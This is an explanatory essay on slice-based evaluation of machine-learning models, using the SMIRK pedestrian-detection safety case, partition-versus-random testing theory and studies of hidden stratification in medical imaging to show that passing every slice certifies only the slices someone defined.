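# Why slice-based evaluation certifies only the slices someone defined

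## What is slice-based evaluation, and what is it meant to show?

Slice-based evaluation tests a machine-learning model on separate, named parts of its test data as well as on the whole. Each part, called a slice, is the set of data that meets a stated condition. For instance, the developer of a pedestrian detector might report separately how often it misses people at night, people in rain, and children. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives "subgroup", "subpopulation" and "stratum" as synonyms for "slice". When the slices are groups of people, researchers call the method disaggregated evaluation, as Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) do in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*.

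Slice-based evaluation exists because an average can look good while the model does badly on a small part of the data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar picks up an object on a collision course, a neural network looks at the camera image and decides whether the object is a pedestrian. The final test set had 202,712 images with a pedestrian, and the network found the pedestrian in 97.9% of them. In 1,031 of these images, the pedestrian was just entering or leaving the camera's view and touched the edge of the frame. The network found the pedestrian in 84.0% of those and missed 165.

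This hardly affects the average. If the slices do not overlap and together contain all the data, the overall rate is the weighted sum R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where rᵢ is the rate on slice i and wᵢ is that slice's share of the data. Pedestrians at the edge of the frame have a weight of about half a percent. If the network had missed every one of them, the overall rate would have dropped only to 97.5%.

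The weights also come from the test set, which may not match real driving. SMIRK's final test set is about one third women, one third men and one third children, because the developers ran the same 616 simulated scenarios for every figure. The operational distribution is how often each situation occurs in real use. Abrecht, Hirsch and other engineers at Bosch call it the "ODD distribution" in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024). An average predicts performance in service only if the test set matches this distribution. Reporting by slice partly solves this problem, because the reader can see each rᵢ and apply other weights.

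A partition is a set of slices that do not overlap and together cover every possible input. Most slice sets used in practice are not partitions. For example, a woman running close to the car at the edge of the frame counts in four of SMIRK's slices.

### The procedure, step by step

Testers begin by choosing attributes. Borg and colleagues chose eight slices: near, far, running, walking, "occluded" (their word for people at the edge of the frame), male, female and children. They chose some because of known weaknesses in the technology and others for fairness. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) asks a language model for 15 to 25 risky conditions for a pedestrian detector in German city traffic. He then prunes the list by hand and weights each slice by how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard detection is and how likely people are to over-trust the system.

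The next step is to label the data with these attributes. In a simulator this takes no extra work, because the script that places the pedestrian also records the distance and speed. With real footage, somebody has to find a signal for each attribute. Hüger tags night from the brightness of the image and crowds from the number of people a detector counts. The language model had also proposed a slice for people at crosswalks. Nobody thought that condition unimportant, but he dropped the slice because he could not tag it reliably with the signals available.

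Labels can also be broader than the data behind them. All 69,292 images in SMIRK's male slice show the same simulated man, a construction worker, because the developers had used the other men for training and earlier tests. Turning on SMIRK's anomaly detector, which rejects unfamiliar objects, raised misses from 54 to 2,600 in the male slice and from 74 to 87 among women. We can't tell from this slice whether the larger increase was due to the man's sex or his work clothes.

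The third step is to measure each slice, which is difficult when a slice contains few examples. Hüger's pool of 1,000 frames contained two night frames and three with glare. A detector that fails on half of all night frames would have a one in four chance of passing two independent ones. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), even moderately large datasets soon leave small samples when testers combine attributes. The paper proposes estimating performance with a regression instead of treating each group in isolation, and reports that this is reliable even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

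Then somebody has to set a pass limit, preferably before seeing the results. One of SMIRK's limits allowed the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. It missed 0.18%, or 3.2% with the anomaly detector on, so it passed either way. The network missed 16% of people at the edge of the frame, or 22% with the anomaly detector on. That slice would have failed the 7% limit, but no separate limit applied to it.

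The percentages alone don't establish that this weakness matters on the road. A person the network misses in one frame may be in full view in the next, and SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 simulated braking tests with pedestrians. Borg and colleagues entered the weakness in a log of known errors and judged the requirements met. That decision is defensible, but someone who read only the word "pass" would not know about it.

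The last step is reporting, where Hüger's rule is to publish every measured result and say which slices have too little data to support much of a conclusion. He also uses slices to choose which frames to inspect. Of the frames chosen this way, 98.5% contain a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% under random selection. The comparison somewhat favors the method because only frames in a risk slice can count as successes. Since 634 of the 1,000 frames are in no risk slice, random selection could not have scored much above 37% on average. Hüger warns that the figures measure the audit's yield, not the detector's robustness.

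### Operating conditions and the safety case

In automated driving, developers first state the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions they designed the system for, and this guides their choice of attributes. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately very narrow: single-lane rural asphalt roads, clear daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h.

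To write such a statement, they draw on an ODD taxonomy, a structured list of attributes such as road type, weather and light. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects to the name, arguing that the published taxonomies, including the international standard ISO 34503, describe the whole world that vehicles might drive in (the operational domain), while any one system's ODD is only a subset of it. He is right about the logic, but the name is still in use.

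In his formal version, the taxonomy contains attributes A₁ to Aₙ, each with a range of possible values. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of those values, and an ODD is a region in it defined by statements such as "road type = motorway", "pedestrian present = false" and "speed < 60 km/h". A tester can define a slice with the same kinds of statements. If something in the world corresponds to no attribute, testers can't write a statement about it or isolate it in a slice.

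The results of this testing usually go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK's safety case has 34 supporting documents, and the slice results are part of the evidence that the network meets its requirements. Developers who follow ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking down, must address both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

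### Three gaps

A tester can follow the procedure faithfully and still miss a failure in three different ways.

A hidden subgroup is a recognisable set of cases that falls inside one or more slices but has no slice of its own. Stanford AI Lab gives a medical example. Models that look for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert as treatment. They often miss a collapsed lung when there is no drain, which could be life-threatening. Many X-ray datasets do not record who has a drain, so a tester who slices by the recorded attributes always mixes patients who have drains with those who don't.

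SMIRK nearly had the same problem. It found 99.8% of pedestrians in the slice nearer than 50 metres and missed 165, the same number it missed in the edge-of-frame slice. Borg and colleagues do not say that these are the same images, but the match suggests that most or all of them are. Without the edge-of-frame slice, the tester would have seen only the 99.8% detection rate.

An untested combination is a set of listed conditions that nobody tested together. For the braking tests, Borg and colleagues divided six attributes (the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and angle, and the speed of the car) into ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations. They ran 25, chosen so that every pair of values would occur together at least once. None of the 25 has a child running straight across the road; the only child who crosses at a right angle walks. The network's still images did include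 children running straight across, but the complete braking system was never tested with one.

The remaining gap is conditions that the taxonomy doesn't list. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of the electric scooter, whose arrival was a surprise. Many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, and a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. An unlisted condition differs from one that lies outside the ODD. SMIRK's developers considered people sitting or lying on the road and excluded them, so they can document that limit. An unlisted condition could not have turned up in their tests by accident because, as they remark, the simulator contains only what they put there.

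These gaps can overlap. A scooter rider at noon satisfies the condition "daylight", so once such riders appear in the test data, they form a hidden subgroup of the daylight slice. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. For a hidden subgroup, the tester may only need to sort existing results differently, while an untested combination needs another test. For an unlisted condition, somebody has to change the list, and even complete coverage of the old list doesn't show that it needs changing.

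### What "unknown unknown" means

People often call unlisted conditions "unknown unknowns", but the phrase has two meanings in this literature. In the first, the condition is unknown to the assessor. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014), a work on computer simulation, describes how modellers leave out a phenomenon in the system that nobody has recognised, and then have no way of detecting that their checks were inadequate.

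In the second sense, an unknown unknown is a case on which the model is highly confident and wrong. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) use the phrase this way in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. Their example is a classifier trained on black dogs and white and brown cats that confidently labels a white dog a cat. Galici, Käser and colleagues (2022), in *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, apply the phrase in the same sense to software that predicts which students will succeed.

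A case can fit one meaning of "unknown unknown" without fitting the other. A tester who has a slice for white dogs will catch the classifier's error at once, however confident the classifier was. A detector may handle an unlisted condition correctly, or with low confidence. From here on, the term has only the first meaning, and refers strictly to a condition with no entry in the taxonomy.

### The slice called "other"

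Adding a slice called "other" makes any list of slices exhaustive. If the list is "clear day", "rain", "night" and "other", every possible input belongs to at least one slice, even an electric scooter in a snowstorm. If the slices are also defined so that they don't overlap, they form a partition. Slices therefore need not leave any input out, but people disagree about what a pass on "other" means.

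Night scenes are all dark, which gives some reason to expect them to resemble one another, but the members of "other" share only the fact that nobody described them. SMIRK has a slice much like this for objects that are not pedestrians. Its developers represented these objects with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and the finished system never braked for any of the shapes in its tests. That is good evidence about simulated geometric shapes, but it is unclear how much it implies about a deer or a drifting plastic bag. Borg and colleagues concede that their negative examples have very limited diversity.

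### The claim in dispute

Abrecht and colleagues hold that the operational design domain (ODD) is too complex and open for anyone to anticipate all rare cases. This suggests a much stronger claim, that unanticipated conditions escape evaluation entirely. A slice needs a stated condition, and people can't state a condition they haven't thought of, so no slice result bears on such a condition.

The step from "no slice" to "no evaluation" is doubtful, and there are two good replies to it. The first is that a better search can find weaknesses nobody has named beforehand. Lakkaraju and colleagues use software to group the data by similarity and by the model's confidence. The software then asks a person for the true labels of selected cases, returning more often to the groups where errors turn up. But the method can find only what is in the data, and they say it does no better than blind search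 unless the recorded features are informative enough to tell one kind of failure from another.

The second reply is representative sampling. If testers draw their cases at random from the operational distribution, conditions that no one has listed or could name will appear in the test about as often as they do in service. A condition that arises on one drive in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 independent drives, and any failure it causes will count in the total. Abrecht and colleagues accept the principle but think even an approximately random sample of something as varied as road traffic is very hard to obtain. The distribution also changes over time, so even a large sample from the year before electric scooters arrived would contain no scooters.

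## What does a pass on every slice prove?

A pass on a slice shows only that the model did well enough on average across that slice. A detector that misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians at night may still miss a much higher percentage of some groups of those pedestrians, just as a model with a good overall score can do badly on one slice. How much worse it can do on a hidden subgroup depends on the subgroup's size.

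### The t/q bound

Suppose a subgroup makes up a share q of a slice. The model fails on the subgroup at rate f and on the rest of the slice at rate g, so the failure rate of the whole slice is r = qf + (1 − q)g. The second term can't be negative, which means that qf is at most r. If the slice passes because r is no higher than a limit t, then

f ≤ t/q.

Under a 1% limit on a slice's failure rate, the model can fail on up to 10% of a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the slice, and on up to half of one that makes up a fiftieth. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the slice or less, the model could fail on every member and the slice would still pass. In general, a pass gives no information about subgroups whose share of the slice is at or below the limit.

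The measured miss rate limits the possible size of an undetected group more tightly than the pass limit does. SMIRK's 7% limit for pedestrians within 50 metres would by itself allow a network to miss everyone in a group making up 7% of those pedestrians. Since the network missed 0.18% of them, only a group making up at most 0.18% could have gone entirely undetected. An entirely missed group makes up exactly 0.18% if it accounts for every failure in the slice, as people at the edge of the frame probably did here.

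A detector can pass every slice and still fail often on a group that nobody defined as a slice. Suppose there are 12 slices that don't overlap, each with 1,000 pedestrians and a failure-rate limit of 1%. In every slice, 0.2% of the pedestrians are carrying large umbrellas. The detector misses 60% of them and 0.5% of everyone else. Ignoring sampling error, the failure rate in each slice is 0.002 × 0.6 + 0.998 × 0.005, or about 0.62%, so all 12 slices pass.

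The 12,000 test cases nevertheless include about 24 umbrella carriers, and the detector missed some 14 of them, a failure rate 120 times that of everyone else. The results include those misses, a little over one per slice, among about 60 others, but nobody has counted them as a group. In a real test of this size, at least one of the 12 slices would exceed the limit by chance almost half the time, but the tester would learn nothing about umbrellas from knowing which slice failed.

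If all 24 umbrella carriers had been in the rain slice, that slice would have had a failure rate of 1.9% and failed, even with the same detector and the same number of misses. The result depends on whether the slices concentrate the failures or spread them out. Tightening the limit is a poor substitute for slices that concentrate them. To rule out a failure rate above 10% in every subgroup with a 0.2% share, the tester would need a limit of 0.02%, or one miss in 5,000, which no slice of 1,000 cases can establish.

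If the slices form a partition and the failure rate in each is at most t, the rate in any mixture of them is also at most t. A pass on the overall average doesn't support this conclusion. A fleet that passes on every slice could do twice as much of its driving at night and the overall rate would stay within the limit. This holds only if the mix of cases inside each slice stays the same. If umbrella carriers rose from 0.2% to 5% of pedestrians, the failure rate in every slice would rise to about 3.5% without any change in the detector.

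### Homogeneous slices

Hidden subgroups would not matter if all the cases in a slice succeeded or all of them failed. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call such a slice homogeneous. They were writing about partition testing of conventional software, in which the tester divides all possible inputs into slices and tries at least one from each. One input is enough to test a homogeneous slice, because every other input in it would have the same outcome.

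Partition testing misses a failure when a slice is not homogeneous, so that the tested input succeeds but another input in the same slice fails in use. Afterwards, someone can always define a narrower slice that would have caught the failure. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to an archer who paints the target around the arrow, a joke they credit to Walt Kelly. Since any program has a finite number of faults, a partition that exposes them all must exist, but the tester would have to know the faults to define it.

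They make this precise by constructing a perfect partition. They divide the inputs by the output the program gives, with an extra group for inputs that produce none. They then divide the inputs by the output the specification requires, and take every intersection of the two divisions. Each resulting slice has one required output and one actual result. If these match, every input in the slice succeeds; otherwise, every input fails.

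One successful test from each non-empty slice therefore proves the program correct. But every input in a mismatched slice fails, so the tests can all succeed only if every mismatched slice is empty, which is what it means for the program to be correct. The paper's example is a program that takes three side lengths and names the type of triangle. A tester can easily pick an equilateral triangle and watch the program print "equilateral". However many such tests succeed, they don't show that there is no isosceles triangle for which the program also prints "equilateral". The tester needs a proof that this slice is empty, and that proof makes the test unnecessary.

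The perfect slices for a pedestrian detector are images with a pedestrian it finds, images with a pedestrian it misses, empty scenes where it reports a pedestrian, and empty scenes where it doesn't. Each slice is homogeneous by definition, but they are useless for planning a test because nobody knows which slice an image belongs to until the detector has run on it.

Slices that a tester can define in advance, such as "night" or "children", usually overlap. Hamlet and Taylor point out that two overlapping slices can both be homogeneous only if the result is the same in both. If any children are out at night, a detector that misses everyone at night can't also find every child. Testers can turn overlapping slices into a partition by treating each intersection as a slice of its own, but the new slices may have no natural meaning, and they are no more certain to be homogeneous than the old ones.

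### Looking for failures and gaining confidence

Practical slices are mixed, so a tester has to sample them. What the results are worth depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to find failures should choose strange and difficult inputs, but estimating how often the software will fail in use requires inputs drawn from the operational distribution, the distribution of inputs in real use. Hamlet and Taylor argue that these two jobs have little in common, and that people routinely confuse them when they hunt for failures with several methods, find no more, and conclude that the software is reliable.

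To have 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs it to succeed on about 4.6 million inputs drawn from the operational distribution. One success in each of 100 slices gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. Drawing the slices cleverly does not make up the difference.

In slice-based evaluation of neural networks, testers often define slices around faults they already know about. For example, a team finds that its detector is weak at night, adds night images to the training data, and retests until the night slice passes. The pass is good evidence that the team reduced that weakness, but it provides little evidence about other weaknesses, because the team chose the slice for a problem it had already found.

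### Slices against random sampling

It would still be surprising if dividing up the inputs made no difference. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared partition testing with random testing, which draws from all the inputs without regard to slices, and Hamlet and Taylor extended the comparison. Their yardstick is the chance of finding at least one failure. With n random tests and an overall failure rate θ, this chance is

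1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

In partition testing, the tester divides the same n tests among the slices, running nᵢ tests in slice i, where the failure rate is θᵢ. The chance of finding at least one failure is one minus the product of (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ over all the slices.

In the simplest version there are K slices, a random input is equally likely to fall in any of them, each gets one test, and all the failures are in one slice. That slice must fail at a rate of Kθ to produce the overall rate θ. With 50 slices and an overall rate of 1%, partition testing finds a failure 50% of the time and random testing 39% of the time, so random testing is 0.79 times as effective. If the overall rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.98, so partitioning barely helps. Partition testing does best when K equals 1/θ, because every input in the bad slice then fails and its one test is certain to find a failure. Even then, random testing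 finds a failure with a probability of about 1 − 1/e, which gives a limiting ratio of 0.63.

Duran and Ntafos used a less tidy model, with 25 or 50 slices of random size and one test in each. Each slice had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. They found little difference between random and partition testing. On average, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of slices, the tests per slice and the spread of failure rates. Partition testing did better throughout, but they report that random testing was always at least 80% as effective.

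In the run with the most nearly homogeneous slices, where good slices failed at most 1% of the time and bad ones at least 99%, partition testing had a 49% chance of finding a failure and random testing had a 34% chance. The ratio of random to partition testing is therefore 0.69, but Hamlet and Taylor print 0.85, perhaps because they averaged the ratios from separate trials. Partition testing's advantage in their main model may be larger than their summary suggests, at least when the slices are nearly homogeneous.

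They also recognised that the model was unrealistic. Its average failure rate was about 4%, far too high for released software, and it did not allow for testers who define slices where they expect failures. When they made the failure-prone slices rarer in use, partition testing's advantage over random testing grew, to 71% against 48% in one run. In another experiment, random inputs seldom reached 24 of the 25 slices. Partition testing was clearly better if each of these had at least a 1% chance of failing completely, but random testing was better if the chance was 0.1%. Making the failure-prone slices less homogeneous reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%.

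Hamlet and Taylor conclude that slices help when they direct more tests to places where failures are likely, and that testers have paid too much attention to covering everything evenly. They recommend "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that was written by the least experienced programmer, has failed before, or makes its designer uneasy. For a detector, this would favor a few slices with known difficulties over a long list of weather conditions.

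A separate comparison in the same work is much less favorable to slices. Here the tester wants assurance that no failure exists anywhere, however rarely it would occur in use. With 20 slices and a permitted probability of 0.1% that a failure remains, each slice has to meet a limit of about 0.005%, which is stricter than the overall limit. In Hamlet and Taylor's table for 90% confidence, partition testing needs 38 times as many tests as random testing, but their stated formulas give about 19 times (roughly 920,000 tests against 48,300). Their ratios at other high confidence levels are also about twice what the formulas give. Partition testing still needs more tests after the correction, but Hamlet and Taylor call this model more questionable than their other one. Testers of neural networks also rarely ask whether any failure exists at all. If they instead want to keep the average failure rate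 below 0.1%, each of the 20 slices only has to stay below 0.1%.

### When slices do better

Hamlet and Taylor concede that partition testing is the only way to test for catastrophic failures so rare that random testing will almost certainly not produce one before the software is in use. An engineer can work backwards from the accident to the conditions that could cause it, using a fault tree (a diagram of how component events combine to produce a failure), and test those conditions directly. If a child runs out from behind a stopped bus once in ten million journeys, random sampling is very unlikely to include the event, but a tester can stage it a hundred times in an afternoon. This is a strong argument for using slices to test rare conditions, but only those that somebody has thought to list.

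Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, disputed the comparison itself and replaced the simulations with a formal analysis. In *Proportional sampling strategy*, a review of this work, Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) summarise the finding that partition testing is strong when it concentrates failing inputs in a slice, but can be many times weaker than random testing when it spreads them thinly and takes too few tests from those slices. Weyuker and Jeng also proved that if all slices are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is never worse than random testing, and the two are exactly equal when failures are spread evenly across the slices. In the umbrella example, every slice fails at 0.62%, so the 12 slices gave the tester no better chance of hitting a failure than a random sample of 12,000 would have.

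Real slices are seldom the same size. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended the result to proportional sampling, in which the number of tests in each slice is proportional to the slice's size. If slice i has a share wᵢ of the inputs and receives wᵢn tests, the probability that partition testing finds no failure is the product of (1 − θᵢ)^(wᵢn) over all slices, which is the weighted geometric mean of the slices' success rates, raised to the power n. For random testing, the probability is the weighted arithmetic mean of those rates, raised to the same power. A geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, so partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure.

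The same researchers later showed that no other allocation guarantees this for every program. A small example shows why. Suppose 90% of cases occur by day and 10% at night, and a tester can run only ten tests. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure if the program fails only by day, on 5% of day cases, or only at night, on 50% of night cases.

| Allocation of ten tests | All failures by day | All failures at night |
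|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 40% |
| Proportional: 9 day, 1 night | 37% | 50% |
| Equal: 5 day, 5 night | 23% | 97% |

Equal allocation does far better than random testing if the detector fails more often at night, and far worse if it fails more often by day. Proportional allocation never does worse than random testing, but it gives up most of the possible gain. *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and Tse, 1997) shows that a tester who knows only how the slices rank by failure rate can move tests towards the worse ones without reducing the chance of finding a failure. That ranking might come from past failures or the complexity of the task. Most slice-based evaluations of neural networks take a similar approach. Developers deliberately collect more night or rain images than the road would provide, relying on their judgment about which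 conditions are hard.

Simeon Ntafos, one of the two researchers who began the comparison, objected in 1998 that proportional sampling makes a stronger method perform like a weaker one, and that the gain is too small to be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues reply that proportional sampling still guarantees at least one test in every slice, which random testing does not. So if any slice fails at a rate of 90%, the chance of finding a failure is at least 90%, however small the slice. They concede that the gain is often modest. In trials on published programs with planted errors, a refined form of proportional sampling beat random testing by 7.5% on average and 27% at most.

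They also report a later analysis that treats the failure rates of the K slices as unknown, independent and equal in expectation. Under those assumptions, partition testing can be up to K times as likely as random testing to find a failure. The difference is greatest when the slices vary widely in size, because random tests then fall repeatedly in the largest slice while partition tests cover them all. This is a more sympathetic model of a tester who suspects a fault but has no idea where it is. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998) also defends partition testing against some of the earlier conclusions.

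Hamlet himself came to a more moderate view. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) accept that random testing is seldom better than partition testing at exposing failures and can be much worse. But they question whether exposing failures is the right goal. A method may excel at finding failures that almost never occur in use, and fixing those hardly makes the software more reliable. Random testing from the operational distribution tends to find the frequent failures first. They note that this argument is based only on how often failures occur and leaves out their severity, which is a large omission for a system that can kill people.

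Partition testing can also become less efficient than random testing if its tests take longer. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) assume perfectly homogeneous slices with one test in each, and compare how long the two methods take to visit slices that together contain 90% of all inputs. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, partition testing is slower on average once each of its tests takes more than 41 milliseconds, including the time needed to work out the slices. In their model, visiting these slices establishes whether the program is correct on 90% of inputs, because each slice is homogeneous. Without homogeneity, it would show only that the tester had tried one input from each of those slices.

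This exchange suggests that the title *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* is a fair warning about release tests with a few cases per slice, but too strong as a general judgment of slices. Proportional sampling is at least as good as random sampling, and well-chosen slices can be much better. However, none of the replies supports the idea that one passing case shows the whole slice would pass.

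### From programs to neural networks

This theory is about conventional programs, and only part of it applies to a trained network. The t/q bound applies unchanged because it depends only on the definition of an average. The argument about perfect slices also applies, provided every input has a correct answer. The assumption that the same input always gives the same output is usually close to true for a trained detector that processes a single image. A driving system that tracks objects over time needs a broader definition of an input. Frankl and colleagues suggest treating a whole sequence, starting from a standard reset state, as one input. For a car, a drive containing thousands of frames would then count as one test.

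The usual reason for expecting slices to be nearly homogeneous is weaker for networks. A conventional program applies the same instructions to all inputs that take the same path through its code, so a tester can use the paths to define slices. A typical image network performs the same sequence of operations on every image and has no separate branch for night or for children. People bring those categories to the data, and the network may respond to something else, as the X-ray models did with chest drains. The network may well treat some groups of images alike, but those groups may not match the tester's labels.

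A test of a network like SMIRK's should be judged by how accurately it measures failure rates, rather than by whether it finds at least one failure. Finding one is an achievement in software that developers expect to release without known faults. But SMIRK's network missed more than 4,000 pedestrians in its final test set, so any sizeable sample, sliced or not, was certain to contain failures. For measuring failure rates, the counterpart of the proportional sampling theorem is a standard result from survey sampling. A random sample of n cases estimates the overall failure rate R with variance R(1 − R)/n. If the tester samples the slices in proportion to their size, the variance is smaller by the sum of wᵢ(rᵢ − R)², divided by n, where wᵢ is each slice's share of the cases and rᵢ is its failure rate. Slices therefore improve the estimate to the extent that their failure rates differ. In the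 umbrella example the rates are equal, so slicing doesn't improve the estimate.

All these formulas assume that the test cases are independent, and image data often violate this assumption badly. A thousand consecutive frames of one pedestrian contain much less information than frames of a thousand different people. SMIRK's male slice is an extreme case because it contains only one simulated man. Frankl and colleagues model a repair as a change that removes a set of failures, though they admit that real repairs don't always work this way. Retraining a network, however, adjusts weights that it uses for every input, so a team that retrains to fix the night slice can't assume that an earlier pass on the rain slice still holds.

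The remaining difference is in how inputs are sampled within a slice. Hamlet and Taylor have the tester choose uniformly among them, reasoning that any known reason to favor some inputs would be a reason to divide the slice further. Nobody can sample uniformly from all possible images of pedestrians at night. Developers use the images their cars or simulators produced, and q in the bound is a subgroup's share of those images, which may be much smaller than its share on the road. If the test data contains no umbrella carriers, q is zero and the bound excludes nothing, however strict the pass limit is.

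## How badly can a model fail inside a slice that it passes?

The t/q bound gives the highest failure rate that a pass allows, but real models may fail far less often. Much of the evidence on how they behave comes from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use "hidden stratification" to mean that data contains important groups that nobody has labelled. They measured its effects in three sets of X-rays.

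The chest-drain example comes from this work. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing neural network for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a drain. The team then had a radiologist label the test images for drains, so that it could measure the network's performance separately for patients with and without one.

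AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's reported AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly describes patients whom doctors had already treated.

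The three figures are slightly inconsistent. If the team had compared every group with the same images of people without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. They don't say which comparison images they used. But the difference between the two groups is far larger than this discrepancy.

The team also tested a network that detects hip fractures, using X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its sensitivity, the share of actual fractures it detects, was 98.1% across 643 fractures. It was lower for the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone (91.1%), and for the 38 fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle (90.0%). Both differences are statistically significant, but the network missed only about 12 fractures in all, about four of them subtle. The result is consistent with a true sensitivity for subtle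 fractures anywhere from about 76% to 96%.

### Three ways of looking

The hip-fracture groups come from a method that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion, in which an expert decides which groups matter and labels the test data by group. They write that the method is "fundamentally limited by the understanding of the schema author". New treatments and unfamiliar diseases can also make the expert's list of groups out of date at any time.

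Error auditing, in which someone searches the model's mistakes for a pattern, revealed the drains. The auditor doesn't have to name the groups in advance, but does have to recognise the pattern, and may overlook a group so rare that it causes only a few errors.

The researchers also tried clustering the images automatically, using the network's internal features, then comparing a cluster with many errors to one with few. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so anyone who looked through both would have had a good chance of noticing the difference.

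The same method did not work on a set of bone and joint X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". The model's AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. But hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and degenerative disease appeared in 12% and 8%. Inspecting these clusters would probably not have revealed either group.

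### Why these groups fail

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest four causes. A group may be rare, so few examples of it appear in training. Its visible signs may be subtle, or its labels may be poor. The model may also rely on something that usually accompanies the condition without being part of it, as it did with the drains.

Degenerative joint disease shows that a hidden group can be large. It made up 43% of the abnormal bone X-rays, but the original labels marked only 60% of the X-rays with this disease as abnormal, compared with 92% of those with fractures. The network was therefore trained on many examples of degenerating joints that were labeled normal.

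The attributes of a group tend to occur together, so it can be hard to tell which one causes a model's failures. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, examined several attributes at once. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed finding even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Race had no significant association with missed findings. A tester who sliced by one attribute at a time could easily misidentify the cause of a weakness.

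Splitting a weak slice may also produce slices that are still mixed. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of a set of face photographs in which young blond men and rosy-cheeked blond men can be separate problems.

### Failures that the records don't describe

A radiologist could name all the groups in the 2019 study. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether clustering could find failures that don't correspond to anything in the records. They trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, using a dataset with 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other diseases. When they sliced the 22,281 test images by these attributes, no group had an accuracy below 60%. When software sorted the images into 15 groups by their appearance and the network's predictions, some groups were below 60%, although most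 were at around 90%.

In a second test, on photographs of skin lesions, the software found a group of 738 images on which the network was only 5% accurate. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so in at least 680 of its roughly 700 errors, the network called a harmless lesion malignant. Errors like these are not missed cancers, but they could send many people for unnecessary examinations.

Nobody knows the true hidden groups in real data, so Bissoto and colleagues also built a test in which they knew the groups. They added two marks to the chest X-rays, a hospital tag in the corner and bright vertical lines. In the training data, each mark appeared more often on images with an enlarged heart, so the network could learn to use the marks as a shortcut. In the strongest version, each mark appeared on 80% of those images and 20% of the others. In the test data, the marks appeared equally often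 on images with and without an enlarged heart, so relying on them caused errors.

The researchers then pretended to know only about the lines. Slicing by the lines showed some difference in accuracy but missed the much larger differences that the tags caused. Without labels for either mark, the clustering software separated the four combinations of marks into groups whose accuracies were close to the true ones, but it also produced one group that matched no combination. This is good evidence that slicing by a known attribute can miss a serious failure and that clustering can find it, at least when the cause is as conspicuous as a tag in the corner of the image.

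### What the worst clusters contain

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives fuller statistics for the heart X-rays. The table compares the range of results across 17 groups from the records with the range across 15 groups from clustering.

| | Groups from the records | Groups from clustering |
|---|---|---|
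| Share with an enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |
| Accuracy | 80–95% | 61–92% |
| Sensitivity | 39–60% | 10–98% |
| AUC | 0.82–0.91 | 0.67–0.89 |

The software had no access to the correct answers, so it couldn't group images by whether the model got them wrong. The researchers formed the groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, and they corrected for the number of comparisons. Accuracy in 11 of the 15 groups still differed significantly from accuracy on the rest of the data, so luck is an unlikely explanation for those differences.

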